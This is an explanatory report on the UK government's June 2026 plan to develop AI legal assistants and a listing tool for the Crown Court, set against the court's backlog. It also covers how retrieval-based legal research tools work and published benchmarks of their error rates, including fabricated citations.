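# AI legal assistants for the Crown Court: the UK government's June 2026 plan

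## The Crown Court, its backlog and how a case gets to trial

On 9 June 2026 David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, announced that the UK government would develop and test AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The assistants, which did not yet exist, were meant to help with legal research and case analysis, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. Judges were already planning to use a separate AI tool to help schedule trials. The government hopes such technology will reduce a backlog of about 81,000 cases.

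### The court and the people who run it

Almost all criminal cases in England and Wales start in a magistrates' court, where lay magistrates or a single district judge sit without a jury. Cases involving the least serious offences, called summary offences, also finish there. Only the Crown Court can try certain offences, including murder, rape and robbery. Theft and many assaults are "either-way" offences, which either court can try. The Crown Court also sentences some people convicted by magistrates and hears appeals from magistrates' decisions. At a Crown Court trial, the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty, while the judge rules on the law and passes sentence.

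The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutes most of these cases, and in serious ones it also decides whether to charge the suspect. Solicitors and barristers act for the defendant, often at public expense through legal aid. His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) runs the buildings and employs the court staff. HMCTS answers to the Ministry of Justice (MoJ), the government department that makes policy and pays for the courts. The MoJ funds the Crown Court by the sitting day, which is one day of hearings in one courtroom.

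Judges, not the Ministry, decide which case is heard in which courtroom on which day, a task called listing. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts*, in force since 1 October 2026, overall responsibility lies with the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, who heads the judiciary. It passes down through senior judges to the Resident Judge, the judge in charge of each Crown Court centre. Listing officers, who are HMCTS employees, fill the lists each day under the Resident Judge's direction. Judges keep this task because the timing of a case can affect its fairness, since witnesses forget and defendants may wait in prison. When the judiciary introduced its *National Listing Framework*, the set of rules that the Practice Direction establishes, it described listing as an integral part of the judicial process and more than a matter of administrative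 convenience. A minister can therefore fund a scheduling tool but cannot order a judge to hear a particular case on a particular day.

### From the first hearing to a trial date

Suppose the police arrest a man after a fight outside a pub, and the CPS charges him with unlawful wounding, an either-way offence. By then, a prosecutor has gone through the police file, including witness statements, medical notes and CCTV, and checked whether the evidence covers each element of the offence.

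At the magistrates' court the prosecution gives the defence an outline of its case. The defence solicitor reads it, looks up the likely sentence and advises the client. The magistrates then consider whether the case is too serious for them. Even if they are willing to keep it, the defendant has traditionally been able to insist on a jury. The government wants to end that choice and give the court the final say, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (October 2026). In this example the case goes up to the Crown Court, and the police or the prosecutor should send a summary with it so that the court can see early whether it is urgent.

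The first main hearing in the Crown Court is the plea and trial preparation hearing, where the defendant pleads guilty or not guilty. Most plead guilty, at this hearing or later. In the last three months of 2025, 61% of defendants who entered a plea in cases sent for trial admitted every charge, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). Another 20% pleaded not guilty and had a jury trial, and the prosecution dropped the case against 18%.

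If the man pleads not guilty, the judge and the advocates work out what the two sides dispute, which witnesses must come and how long the trial will last. The judge sets a timetable for the remaining preparation and decides the case's priority based on how much delay would harm the people involved and the fairness of the trial. The court can then look for a date. These decisions rely on information from the lawyers, who must estimate the trial's length in days, half days or hours, including time for the jury to deliberate. If a lawyer gives an estimate before knowing the case papers well, it may disrupt the court's schedule months later.

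Two sets of documents follow. The first is the evidence the prosecution relies on. The CPS serves it on the defence, meaning it formally hands it over, and the lawyers and the judge work from it. The second is material that the police collected but the prosecution does not intend to use. In the pub case, this might include footage from cameras further down the street, the contents of two phones and a note of what a passer-by told an officer. The police list this material in schedules. In a step called disclosure, the prosecution must give the defence anything in it that could undermine the prosecution's case or help the defendant's.

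Disclosure is slow because somebody has to look through material that mostly turns out not to matter. The government commissioned the *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* from the former senior judge Sir Brian (now Lord) Leveson because of the backlog, and it appeared in two parts in July 2025 and February 2026. The review found that the growing volume of digital evidence had made disclosure more complex and less efficient, and warned that failures of disclosure can lead to miscarriages of justice. An overlooked phone message might, for example, support a claim of self-defence.

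Lawyers and judges do legal research at several points in a case. The prosecution may want the jury to hear about the defendant's previous conviction for violence, and the defence may object. Each side then looks up the statute and earlier decisions and writes an argument, and the judge checks the authorities before ruling. Later the judge must write directions explaining the law of self-defence to the jury and, if the jury convicts, work through the sentencing guidelines.

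Scheduling does not stop once the case has a date, either. Courts direct the parties to file certificates stating whether they are ready for trial. Under the rules that the Judiciary of England and Wales brought in this October, the last month before the trial then runs as follows:

- Four weeks before the trial week, the court publishes an Advance List of the trials planned for it.
- During the third week before, listing or case progression staff meet the CPS and the Witness Care Unit, which keeps in touch with witnesses, to review each trial. They must take account of the certificates and of anything the defence has sent in.
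- Two weeks before, the court publishes a Firm List.
- On the day before, it publishes the Daily List, in draft by noon where practicable and in final form by 15:30.

Nobody may move a trial date without good reason. A listing officer can sometimes move the date if both sides agree and the Resident Judge's instructions allow it. Otherwise, a party must ask a judge at a hearing, which takes up court time.

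### What happens on the day

Official statistics classify trials by what happens on the day they are listed to start. An effective trial goes ahead. A trial is cracked if the case ends without being tried, typically because the defendant pleads guilty at the last moment or the prosecution drops the case. An ineffective trial does not go ahead and needs another date. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) has the latest figures. Of 7,766 Crown Court trials in April to June 2026, 44% were effective, 31% cracked and 25% ineffective.

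Unlike an ineffective trial, a cracked trial ends the case, although the witnesses may have travelled for nothing and the courtroom may stand empty for the rest of the day. The most common reason for an ineffective trial is overlisting, where a court schedules more trials than it can hear. Overlisting accounted for 26% of ineffective Crown Court trials in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. The defendant's absence accounted for 11% and an unprepared prosecution for 10%.

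Listing officers know that nearly a third of trials will crack, so they overlist, scheduling more than one trial for the same courtroom to keep it busy. When none of them cracks, at least one has to be postponed to a new date. Better predictions of which trials will go ahead would reduce these postponements, which is one reason for the interest in using software for listing.

These percentages leave out vacated trials, which courts take off the list before the trial date, so they miss a good deal of rescheduling. Courts vacated 5,788 trials in the last quarter of 2025, the highest number in the series, while 7,006 stayed on the list. A third of the vacated trials came off because the defendant had changed their plea to guilty, and 14% because the court expected to run out of time.

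### The size and age of the backlog

The backlog is the number of cases the Crown Court has received but not yet completed. Official statistics call these open cases. The table shows year-end totals from the Ministry of Justice alongside trial outcomes for the same years.

| Period | Open cases at end | Effective | Cracked | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43,170 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| 2018 | 33,188 | 51% | 35% | 14% |
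| 2019 | 38,341 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| 2020 | 57,378 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| 2022 | 63,142 | 38% | 25% | 36% |
| 2024 | 74,472 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| 2025 | 80,462 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| April–June 2026 | 80,829 | 44% | 31% | 25% |

The Crown Court backlog stood at a record 80,829 cases on 30 June 2026, according to figures released on 24 September. The next release is due on 10 December. Small changes in these totals call for some caution because the Ministry revises them. It first put the total for the end of December 2025 at 80,203, the source of the 80,200 quoted around the time of Lammy's speech. The Bar Council's *New court stats cast serious doubts over plans to cut jury trials* recorded that the next quarter's statistics had changed this to 80,098, and it now stands at 80,462. The backlog has almost stopped rising for now. It grew by nearly 6,900 cases in 2024 and about 6,000 in 2025,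 but by fewer than 400 in the first half of 2026, which is roughly the size of those revisions.

The total counts every open case, including those that have just arrived or are about to finish, so it can never be zero. At the end of 2025 it equalled about eight months of the court's work. The age of open cases is a better guide to delay, and it has risen too. The median open case was 188 days old at the end of 2025, up from 90 days in 2019, and just over 21,000 cases had been open for a year or more. By October 2026 the Ministry of Justice said almost a third of the nearly 81,000 open cases had been open that long.

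Contested cases take the longest to be heard. Defendants who pleaded not guilty and had a jury trial waited a median of 48.9 weeks from the case's arrival at the Crown Court to its main hearing, up from 27.1 weeks at the end of 2019. The median for all defendants, including the many who plead guilty, was 9.6 weeks. Leveson found that trial dates in the worst-affected courts ran into 2030.

The pressure is also uneven across the country, so a tool that saves an hour per case will matter more in some places than in others. London had 19,339 open cases at the end of 2025, 21% more than a year earlier, while the total in the North West fell by 2%. According to Senedd Research, Baroness Carr told members of the Welsh parliament that Wales was completing more Crown Court cases than it received.

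### Why it grew

The pandemic is the most visible cause. In 2020 the court received about 95,500 cases and completed about 76,600, so the backlog grew by 19,000, a little under half of the increase since the end of 2019. But the backlog had already begun to rise in 2019, and it has risen every year since.

Leveson regards chronic underfunding at every stage as the most significant cause. The Ministry's day-to-day spending for 2025/26 was set to be 14% lower in real terms than in 2007/08. Criminal legal aid has effectively shrunk, and solicitors and barristers are leaving criminal work. Baroness Carr largely agrees in her foreword to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026). She writes that the pandemic raised the caseload sharply, but that the largest factor was many years of underinvestment. She welcomed the government's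 decision to remove the cap on Crown Court sitting days this year.

Leveson also gives causes other than money. Trials take longer than they used to, partly because Parliament and the courts have added safeguards, which he thinks valuable, and partly because phones produce so much evidence. Violence and sexual offences make up a larger share of the work. Barristers went on strike over fees in 2022, when the ineffective rate reached 36%. Prisoners arrive late from distant jails. Delay also causes more delay, since a defendant whose trial is years away has less reason to plead guilty early and may hope that the witnesses will give up.

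Other accounts emphasise different causes of the backlog. The Ministry of Justice, on its website about modernising the courts, points to demand, because more police officers bring more charges. It projects a backlog of over 200,000 by 2035 without action. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Crown Court backlog exacerbated by post-pandemic productivity slump* found that the courts had got through less work, and that harder cases could explain only part of the fall. After adjusting for complexity, the institute estimated that productivity had recovered to its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2024, though not by enough to reduce the backlog.

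These explanations are more compatible than they may seem. The Crown Court both received and completed 18% more cases in 2025 than in 2019, so it has roughly kept pace with the growth in demand. But in 2019 it was already completing fewer cases than it received, and it has never had the spare capacity to clear the cases that built up during the pandemic. It also completed fewer cases in 2025 (about 114,500) than in 2016 (about 120,000), though the average case was harder in 2025.

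### What a language model is

Much of the work in the pub case was reading documents and looking up law, which the AI legal assistants are supposed to help with. The Ministry did not name the technology behind them in its June announcement, but products that do this kind of work are now generally built on language models, so these probably will be too.

A language model is an AI system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes a reply to a question or document by making these predictions one after another, and further training makes the replies useful as answers or summaries. The replies are often accurate, but the model produces false sentences by the same process and in the same confident tone as true ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by how they are written.

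Case citations follow a regular pattern of names, years and court abbreviations, so an AI model can produce one that looks normal but belongs to no real case. It can also attribute invented words to a real judgment. Lawyers call these fabricated citations, and The Justice Gap's *Justice Secretary announces plans to integrate AI into Crown Courts* (2026) raised the problem in reporting Lammy's speech. The only sure way to catch one is to look up the case and read it.

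## What the government announced in June 2026 and what has followed

The Ministry of Justice's 9 June press release covers four AI tools, which were then at very different stages. Only two of them, the AI legal assistants and the listing tool, are for the Crown Court. Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes conversations, is for probation officers, and a similar transcription tool is for judges in the Immigration and Asylum Tribunals.

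| Tool | Purpose | Users | Stage on 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI legal assistants | Legal research, case analysis and other routine casework | "Legal professionals and staff" | Not yet developed |
| Listing tool | Finding trial-ready cases and grouping similar hearings | Judges, with listing officers | Planned, with pilots of AI listing software at two courts |
| Justice Transcribe | Recording and transcribing meetings with offenders | Probation officers | In use across England and Wales |
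| Tribunal transcription tool | Transcribing case notes | Immigration and asylum judges | On trial |

### The two Crown Court tools

The Ministry intends to develop the assistants with legal experts and AI companies. It did not say which tasks count as routine casework. In the pub case, they might include finding earlier decisions on self-defence or drawing up a timeline from the witness statements, but these examples are guesses based on similar products. The Ministry also promised "streamlined case management processes", without saying what would change or whether AI would be involved.

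The government has promised to develop and test the assistants, but not to introduce them. Trials will take place in what the Ministry calls highly controlled environments before anyone uses the software in the Crown Court. If the software then meets the standard that judges and lawyers require, the Ministry will consider a rollout.

The listing tool was further along. The Ministry said that judges were already planning to use it, and the government had been piloting AI listing software at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts since at least February. It is unclear from the release whether this is the same software. The Judiciary of England and Wales sounded more tentative in July, when it described its work with HMCTS as exploring how AI could help judges, supported by listing officers, make listing decisions.

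### The two transcription tools

Justice Transcribe is the only one of the four in everyday use. Probation officers, who supervise offenders in the community, have had to type up their handwritten notes after each meeting. The tool records the conversation and writes it up instead. The Law Society Gazette reported that the Ministry built it in-house. Every probation officer in England and Wales now has it. Officers first used it on 7 October 2025 and had summarised more than 800,000 meetings with it by June, according to Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court*.

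The Ministry estimates that Justice Transcribe could free up 18,750 days of officers' time a year. Lammy's much-quoted remark about saving thousands of days of work also referred to probation staff. Neither figure is evidence about the legal assistants, because writing up a conversation is a different job from finding the right law and applying it. An officer who was in the room can also spot many mistakes in a transcript from memory, which a barrister checking a summary of 500 unread pages cannot do.

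The Immigration and Asylum Tribunals hear appeals against Home Office decisions, such as refusals of asylum. They have no juries and do not try criminal cases. Judges there are testing a tool that transcribes their case notes, and the Ministry will consider extending it to other courts and tribunals after the test. It could eventually reach Crown Court judges, though the Ministry has not promised this.

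Contractors currently produce the transcripts of Crown Court proceedings. The Ministry has also planned a study of whether Justice Transcribe could do this accurately enough while cutting the time and cost, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts*.

### What press reports mixed up

Several news reports conflated the two Crown Court tools. Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants* reported that judges would receive assistants to help them prepare cases, and it described legal research and identifying trial-ready cases as parts of the same pilot. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) also included judges among the assistants' users and case listing among their tasks, although it noted that the technology was yet to be developed. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for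 Crown Courts at London Tech Week* kept the tools separate.

The distinction matters because the tools would fail in different ways, and different people would have to catch the mistakes. An assistant that invents a precedent could mislead a lawyer and, if nobody checks, the judge. A listing tool that wrongly marks a trial as ready could waste a day in court and send witnesses home.

The Ministry offered the assistants to "legal professionals and staff", which could include prosecutors, defence solicitors, barristers and lawyers employed by HMCTS. It might also include judges, but the Ministry named judges when it described the listing tool, so they are probably not the main intended users of the assistants. The Ministry also did not say whether both the prosecution and the defence would get access. If only prosecutors had an assistant, any time it saved would benefit only one side of the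 case.

Judges can already use Microsoft Copilot on eJudiciary, their own IT platform, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026). Copilot is a general-purpose commercial AI assistant and is separate from the assistants that Lammy announced.

Some readers will also have thought that work on the assistants had started. Bernama's *UK Government Trials AI Tools In Courts To Cut Backlog* (2026) reported that the government had begun piloting AI in the Crown Court. The Ministry is partly to blame, because its release opens by saying, in the present tense, that the government is piloting AI there. That was accurate for the listing software but not for the assistants.

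Scottish Legal News made two smaller errors. It put "England" in its headline, but the Crown Court also covers Wales. It also reported that ministers expected to save thousands of hours of preparation time, but the Ministry's release contains no estimate of the time either Crown Court tool would save.

### What the Ministry left out

The release does not name a supplier for the assistants or give a budget, a timetable, test locations or criteria for success. The Law Society Gazette reported the same day that the rollout date and the participants were yet to be confirmed. The Ministry told the paper that it wanted the technology running as soon as possible but that testing would take priority.

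Some of these gaps are normal at this early stage. The Ministry cannot name the winner of a competition it has not yet run. The missing measures of success are harder to excuse, because the Ministry could have chosen them without knowing who would build the software. For example, it could have proposed counting the hours a lawyer spends preparing a case, or the errors in a summary. If the Ministry chooses the measures after seeing the results, it could more easily present a weak trial as a good one.

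The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, asked for a thorough evaluation of the pilot and publication of the results. In its release, the Ministry did not commit to publishing anything.

The Criminal Bar Association, which represents barristers who work in the criminal courts, was worried about the cost. Its vice-chair, Andrew Thomas KC, welcomed the announcement but warned against "blowing the precious MoJ budget on technology", the Law Society Gazette reported later that week. He cited the troubled introduction of the Common Platform, HMCTS's digital system for managing criminal cases.

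Lammy did not fill these gaps in his reported remarks at London Tech Week. Advance reports said he would give a speech, but London Tech Week's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists the session as a conversation with Murad Ahmed, technology news editor of the *Financial Times*. Lammy told the audience that AI would complement the work of judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers without replacing them, and that the government did not want AI agents deciding cases. The organisers' description of the session went much further, presenting AI as having already reduced backlogs at a time when the Crown Court's backlog was at a record level.

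### Where the plan came from

The Ministry had been preparing to use more AI for about a year. In July 2025 it published its AI Action Plan for Justice, a three-year strategy, and set up a Justice AI Unit to carry it out. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research on social policy, found that deployment was outpacing independent evidence about how AI affects the people the justice system serves.

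The listing tool originated in the Leveson review. Leveson published the second part, on efficiency, on 4 February 2026. In recommendation 92 he asked senior judges for a national listing framework that software developers could readily turn into a digital tool. Recommendations 94 and 95 were about using new technology, particularly AI, to improve scheduling.

Lammy took up all three on 24 February, in a speech at a Microsoft event in London and a written statement to Parliament. The statement, UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), announced that the Lady Chief Justice would publish the framework and that the listing pilots had begun. The Ministry of Justice's *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system* also describes his plans to use AI to transcribe more hearings, including in the Immigration and Asylum Tribunals, remove names from court material and summarise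 judgments. The tribunal trial in the June release therefore continued a plan that was already public.

The legal assistants are harder to trace. The "New AI courts assistant" promised in the Ministry's February release was probably the listing tool. The Ministry mentioned it together with the listing framework, as a way to standardise listing, and the only assistant it went on to describe was one for scheduling cases. Software for legal research in the Crown Court seems to have been new in June. The change in what "assistant" meant may help explain why reporters mixed up the two tools.

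Shortly after the February speech, an MP asked how much it would cost to roll out the "AI courts assistant" across HMCTS. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, replied on 9 March that HMCTS was expanding its use of AI in a range of ways and that the Ministry had not published a single estimate, according to Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026). Her answer is one of the few official ones about cost, and it confirms that the public had no overall figure for AI in the courts. It probably was not about the legal assistants, which the Ministry had not yet announced.

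AI was also a fairly small part of what Lammy promised in February. Besides lifting the cap on sitting days, he announced case coordinators for every Crown Court and backed "blitz courts", which hear many similar cases over a short period. He told Parliament that delays would fall only if greater efficiency was combined with structural reform and investment.

### From June to September

The day after Lammy's announcement, Baroness Carr told a House of Lords committee that she was "cautiously positive" about AI, and described it as doing the laundry so that judges could do the art. Her examples for the backlog were about scheduling, such as finding out which cases were ready and which courts had room for them.

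The clearest official statement about the assistants came on 17 July, after an MP asked what standards the Ministry had set to measure their safe and ethical use during the trial period. The Ministry's reply, UK Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2026), sets out the rules that apply to all its AI tools. Staff must test a tool for accuracy, bias, fairness and reliability before deployment, and a suitably qualified person must review its output before anyone relies on it. The Ministry gave no standards specific to the assistants and said their trials had yet to begin.

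On the same day, the judiciary published its response to Leveson, along with an account of work by the Criminal Courts Improvement Group, which brings senior judges together with agencies such as HMCTS and the CPS. The group's members had agreed that AI needed strong guardrails and strict confidentiality rules, and that it must assist human decision-making rather than replace it. They were also supporting work on "a range of new AI tools", which the judiciary did not name.

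In July the Home Office accepted 35 of the 45 recommendations in a separate review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC, including proposals to legislate for the use of AI in disclosure, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). The AI would help police forces manage digital evidence. This overlaps with the case analysis planned for the assistants, but police officers would use it, and earlier in the case.

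Sackman spoke about AI in the courts again on 15 September, at a conference of City of London lawyers. She said she did not want a two-tier system in which the largest law firms used advanced AI while the courts were stuck in "the analogue age". She also said that the Ministry was adopting transcription and case summarisation tools for judges (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). Summarising a case is close to what the assistants would do, but she did not connect the judges' tools with the June plan, so her remark does not show progress on it.

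### A new minister and the response to Leveson

A Ministry of Justice announcement dated 4 October shows that Alex Norris had replaced Lammy as Justice Secretary. Sackman remained courts minister. Lammy had personally promoted AI in the courts, appearing at two technology events in four months, so the plan lost its most prominent supporter when he left.

Eight days later the government published its full response to Leveson's 180 recommendations. It accepted the overwhelming majority, at least in principle, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026). Norris and Sackman promoted video technology, and the Ministry's announcement did not mention the AI legal assistants. Defendants in custody in at least four police force areas will attend their first hearing by video link from the police station, at a cost of £17.4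 million. The government will also spend up to £5 million on the case coordinators that Lammy had promised.

The response does deal with AI. Hilborne (2026), in *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market*, reported that the government had accepted several of Leveson's recommendations on it. They cover four uses:

- making systems easier for criminal justice staff to use
- helping the police to process evidence
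- improving decision-making at the CPS
- helping the courts with translation and transcription.

Legal research is not among them. An assistant that analyses case material could fit under the work for the police or the CPS, but accepting those recommendations does not commit the government to the product Lammy described. Many of the other commitments in the response are also conditional. Some of the money for training defence solicitors, for instance, depends on the next spending review.

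In the same week, the government made a bigger change by announcing that it would amend the Courts and Tribunals Bill to remove its proposals to limit jury trials, so juries would continue to hear almost all Crown Court cases. Lammy had argued in February that structural reform was essential to reducing delay. Without that part of the reform, the government will have to rely more on extra sitting days and efficiency measures, including AI.

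### The position in December 2026

The Ministry's most recent AI news concerns private companies. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Ministry has confirmed another £3.6 million to extend LawtechUK, a programme that supports legal technology businesses, to March 2029. In a response to a parliamentary committee, the government also praised four companies that use AI to improve access to justice. One of them, Contend, offers the public an AI legal assistant that explains their rights and helps them prepare documents. It has no stated connection with the Crown Court plan.

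The July answer is the latest known official statement on the Crown Court assistants. Nothing in the government's later announcements shows that a trial has started or that a developer has been chosen, but a department can sign a contract or begin early testing without a press release, so the assistants' current status is uncertain. The government reminded the committee that central government departments must publish details of their AI tools under the algorithmic transparency recording standard, so more information should appear if the Ministry puts the assistants into use.

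## How an AI assistant does legal research, and how often it is wrong

The Ministry of Justice did not publish a design for the Crown Court assistants when it announced them, but they will probably work much like current legal research products. These products look up relevant documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short.

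Bradley's *The Use of Generative AI in the UK Criminal Justice Court System* describes an HMCTS pilot in which court staff put questions to a "knowledge retrieval assistant". It searched more than 300 documents and returned a short summary with its source. Legal research needs a far larger collection, and the documents in it often conflict.

### One question, step by step

In the pub case, the prosecution wants the jury to hear about the defendant's previous conviction for violence. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 gives seven routes for admitting such evidence. One covers convictions that help show a tendency to commit the kind of offence charged, but the judge must exclude a conviction if admitting it would make the trial too unfair. Suppose the defence barrister asks an AI assistant whether the conviction is likely to be admitted.

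The assistant first turns the question into searches. The Act's term is "bad character", so a search for "previous convictions" alone would miss some judgments. A good language model will supply the legal term by itself, but it is less reliable when the question contains a mistake. For example, a barrister might ask how to apply the ten-year limit on old convictions. English law has no fixed limit, but American federal courts have a ten-year rule for convictions used to attack a witness's honesty, and an assistant that accepts the premise may retrieve that rule. Such questions cause errors even when the assistant has a database to search. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) found that when a legal expert wrote questions with false premises, between about 7% and 55% of the answers contained an unsupported claim, depending on the system and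 the body of law.

Next, the assistant searches a database of statutes and judgments. Many products search by meaning as well as by keyword. They convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then convert the question in the same way and return the passages whose numbers are closest to it.

But similar text may have no legal force. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the applicable rule varies with place and time, which a comparison of wording can easily miss. A 1995 judgment about a defendant's previous convictions would look highly relevant in the pub case, but the 2003 Act replaced the rules it applied. An Australian judgment might look just as relevant but would not bind an English judge.

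The search can also miss the judgment that matters. *UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026) measured this with UK judgments from the National Archives. Search models were given paragraphs in which a judge had cited a particular paragraph of an earlier case, with the citation hidden, and had to find the cited paragraph among 8,739 candidates. The best model ranked it first 54% of the time. Another model, which also used the neighbouring paragraphs, placed it in the top 50 results 93% of the time. The test may understate how useful the models are, because it counts only the paragraph the judge chose, when others might have served as well. But a real search would be harder, because it would have to cover the full collection of 64,284 judgments.

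A search also can't find a judgment that isn't in the database. In the National Archives collection, judgments from the Criminal Division of the Court of Appeal start in 2003 and those of the Supreme Court in 2009. That covers most of the case law on the 2003 Act, but some of the leading judgments on self-defence, the other legal issue in the pub case, are decades older. Commercial databases go back much further, so the Ministry's choice of database will affect how often the assistants miss a relevant judgment.

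Newer assistants search, read the results and search again. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, a test of AI models on American legal research updated in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 made about 40 searches and other tool calls per question. GPT-5.6 Sol made 173 and did about equally well. Repeated searching can find an authority that the first attempt missed. It can also compound an error, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of these systems, because an early false statement may steer later searches.

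The language model then writes the answer, and here it can misread a good source. When Magesh and colleagues tested commercial products in 2024, Westlaw's AI tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided in one case. In others it treated a party's argument as the court's ruling. The equivalent in the pub case would be to present a prosecutor's submission as the Court of Appeal's view when the court had rejected it. Models may also answer from general knowledge instead of the document supplied. They commonly did so in Vals AI's *CaseLaw*, a test on Canadian judgments, despite instructions not to.

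The assistant attaches citations to its answer, usually as links. A working link shows that a case exists, but the case may not support the sentence next to it. One answer from the Lexis+ AI product, on American abortion law, linked to a real judgment that was still valid, but relied on that judgment's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overturned. A lawyer who checked only whether the linked judgment was still valid would have missed the error. Magesh and colleagues consider such mistakes potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

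Last, the barrister has to check each citation by opening the judgment, finding the passage, comparing it with the assistant's sentence, and making sure that no later case or statute has changed the law. A chatbot is a poor substitute for this check. Bradley describes how two law librarians gave several chatbots an invented citation, with mixed results. One replied that the case "appears to be fictional" only after further prompting.

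### Why retrieval reduces fabrication without ending it

Language models are very bad at citing cases when they have no database to search. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on American cases without giving them a database. On the tasks that depended most on recalling authorities, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time.

Invented cases can be elaborate. Linklaters' *Australia – Allens AI Australian Law Benchmark* describes how Claude 2, an early model, made up an Australian case closely resembling a real English one between the software company Navitaire and easyJet. The invented case's citation named an Australian court, and the budget airline Jetstar replaced easyJet.

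The model can copy a case's name and citation from a retrieved document. The software can also check every citation against the database and block any that has no match. Fabricated citations are therefore the easiest errors to prevent, and a Crown Court assistant that still produced them would be badly designed.

Early tests found fewer errors when an AI system could search a legal database. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which public chatbots gave false answers about American court cases between 58% and 88% of the time. That same year, Magesh and colleagues put different questions to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that search such databases, and found false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time. GPT-4 did worse on the same questions without a database. All these systems are now out of date, so the figures are not a guide to what the Ministry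 could buy today.

Retrieval cannot remove the remaining errors because the model still has to interpret the documents. *SoK* lists several ways this can go wrong. The retrieved passages may be on the right topic without answering the question, they may conflict with each other, or the model may miss something in the middle of a long text. If the passages leave a gap, the model can invent a plausible sentence to fill it.

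A small error rate per claim also adds up over a long answer. The best of the eight systems that Das and colleagues tested, which used GPT-5, made about 18 separate claims per answer on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but 20% of its answers contained at least one. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 24% of answers would contain one, because the chance that all 18 claims are supported is 0.985 to the power of 18, or about 76%. The actual figure is a little lower because some answers contained several unsupported claims.

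*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that prominent American law firms filed invented material as recently as April 2026. In England, 40% of the case citations in an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank were invented, according to The Justice Gap. When Lammy was asked about such errors after his June announcement, he accepted that AI can go wrong and said this was why piloting mattered.

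### What the tests have measured

There appears to be no published test of a retrieval-based research tool on English criminal law. Premasiri and Ranasinghe tested only the search step. The closest test of written answers is *UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark*, which the law firm Linklaters last updated in February 2025. It covers ten areas of practice, but it is unclear from Linklaters' summary whether crime is one of them. It also tested general chatbots, which newer models have since overtaken.

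The best evidence on current tools therefore comes from American law, mostly from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In October 2025, before *Legal Research Bench*, it published *VLAIR*, which compared AI products with practising lawyers.

| Test | What it tested | Questions | Who marked the answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linklaters, February 2025 | OpenAI o1 and Gemini 2.0 | 50 on English law | Senior lawyers | 6.4 and 6.0 out of 10 |
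| Vals AI, October 2025 | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT | 200 on US law | Lawyers and law librarians, without knowing whose answer it was | Accuracy scores of 78% to 81% |
| Vals AI, August 2026 | AI models with search tools | 208 on US law | An AI model, using lawyers' checklists | Best model met every requirement on 55% of questions |
| Das and colleagues, August 2026 | Eight retrieval systems | 317 on the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code | Comparison with answers that experts had approved | 8% to 48% of answers had an unsupported claim |

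These percentages measure different things, so readers cannot rank the tools by comparing rows. The worst results in the last row came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, fairly old model that the Ministry would be unlikely to choose.

In the October 2025 comparison, the AI products did better than the lawyers, even though the lawyers could use their usual research resources. The lawyers worked without generative AI and averaged 71% for accuracy, according to a LawSites article republished by Xira. Part of the gap may reflect style, since the lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for leaving things out. But they received fewer zeros than the AI products and did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where context and judgment mattered.

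That comparison also left out the three biggest suppliers of AI legal research, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication. Since July 2025, all 92 barristers at Furnival Chambers, a London criminal set, have had access to Thomson Reuters' Westlaw UK research service with the CoCounsel AI assistant. No independent study seems to have measured how accurate that product is on criminal law.

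The August 2026 test is harder, and its marking is closer to what a court needs. Lawyers listed the points that a correct answer to each question must contain, about nine on average, and an answer passed only if it included them all. The top model, Claude Opus 5, earned 91% of the available points but passed only 55% of the questions, so most of its failed answers were nearly right. In the pub case, an assistant might explain the tendency route correctly but leave out the judge's duty to consider unfairness. Vals AI argues that such an answer can be more dangerous than a plainly wrong one because it seems sound.

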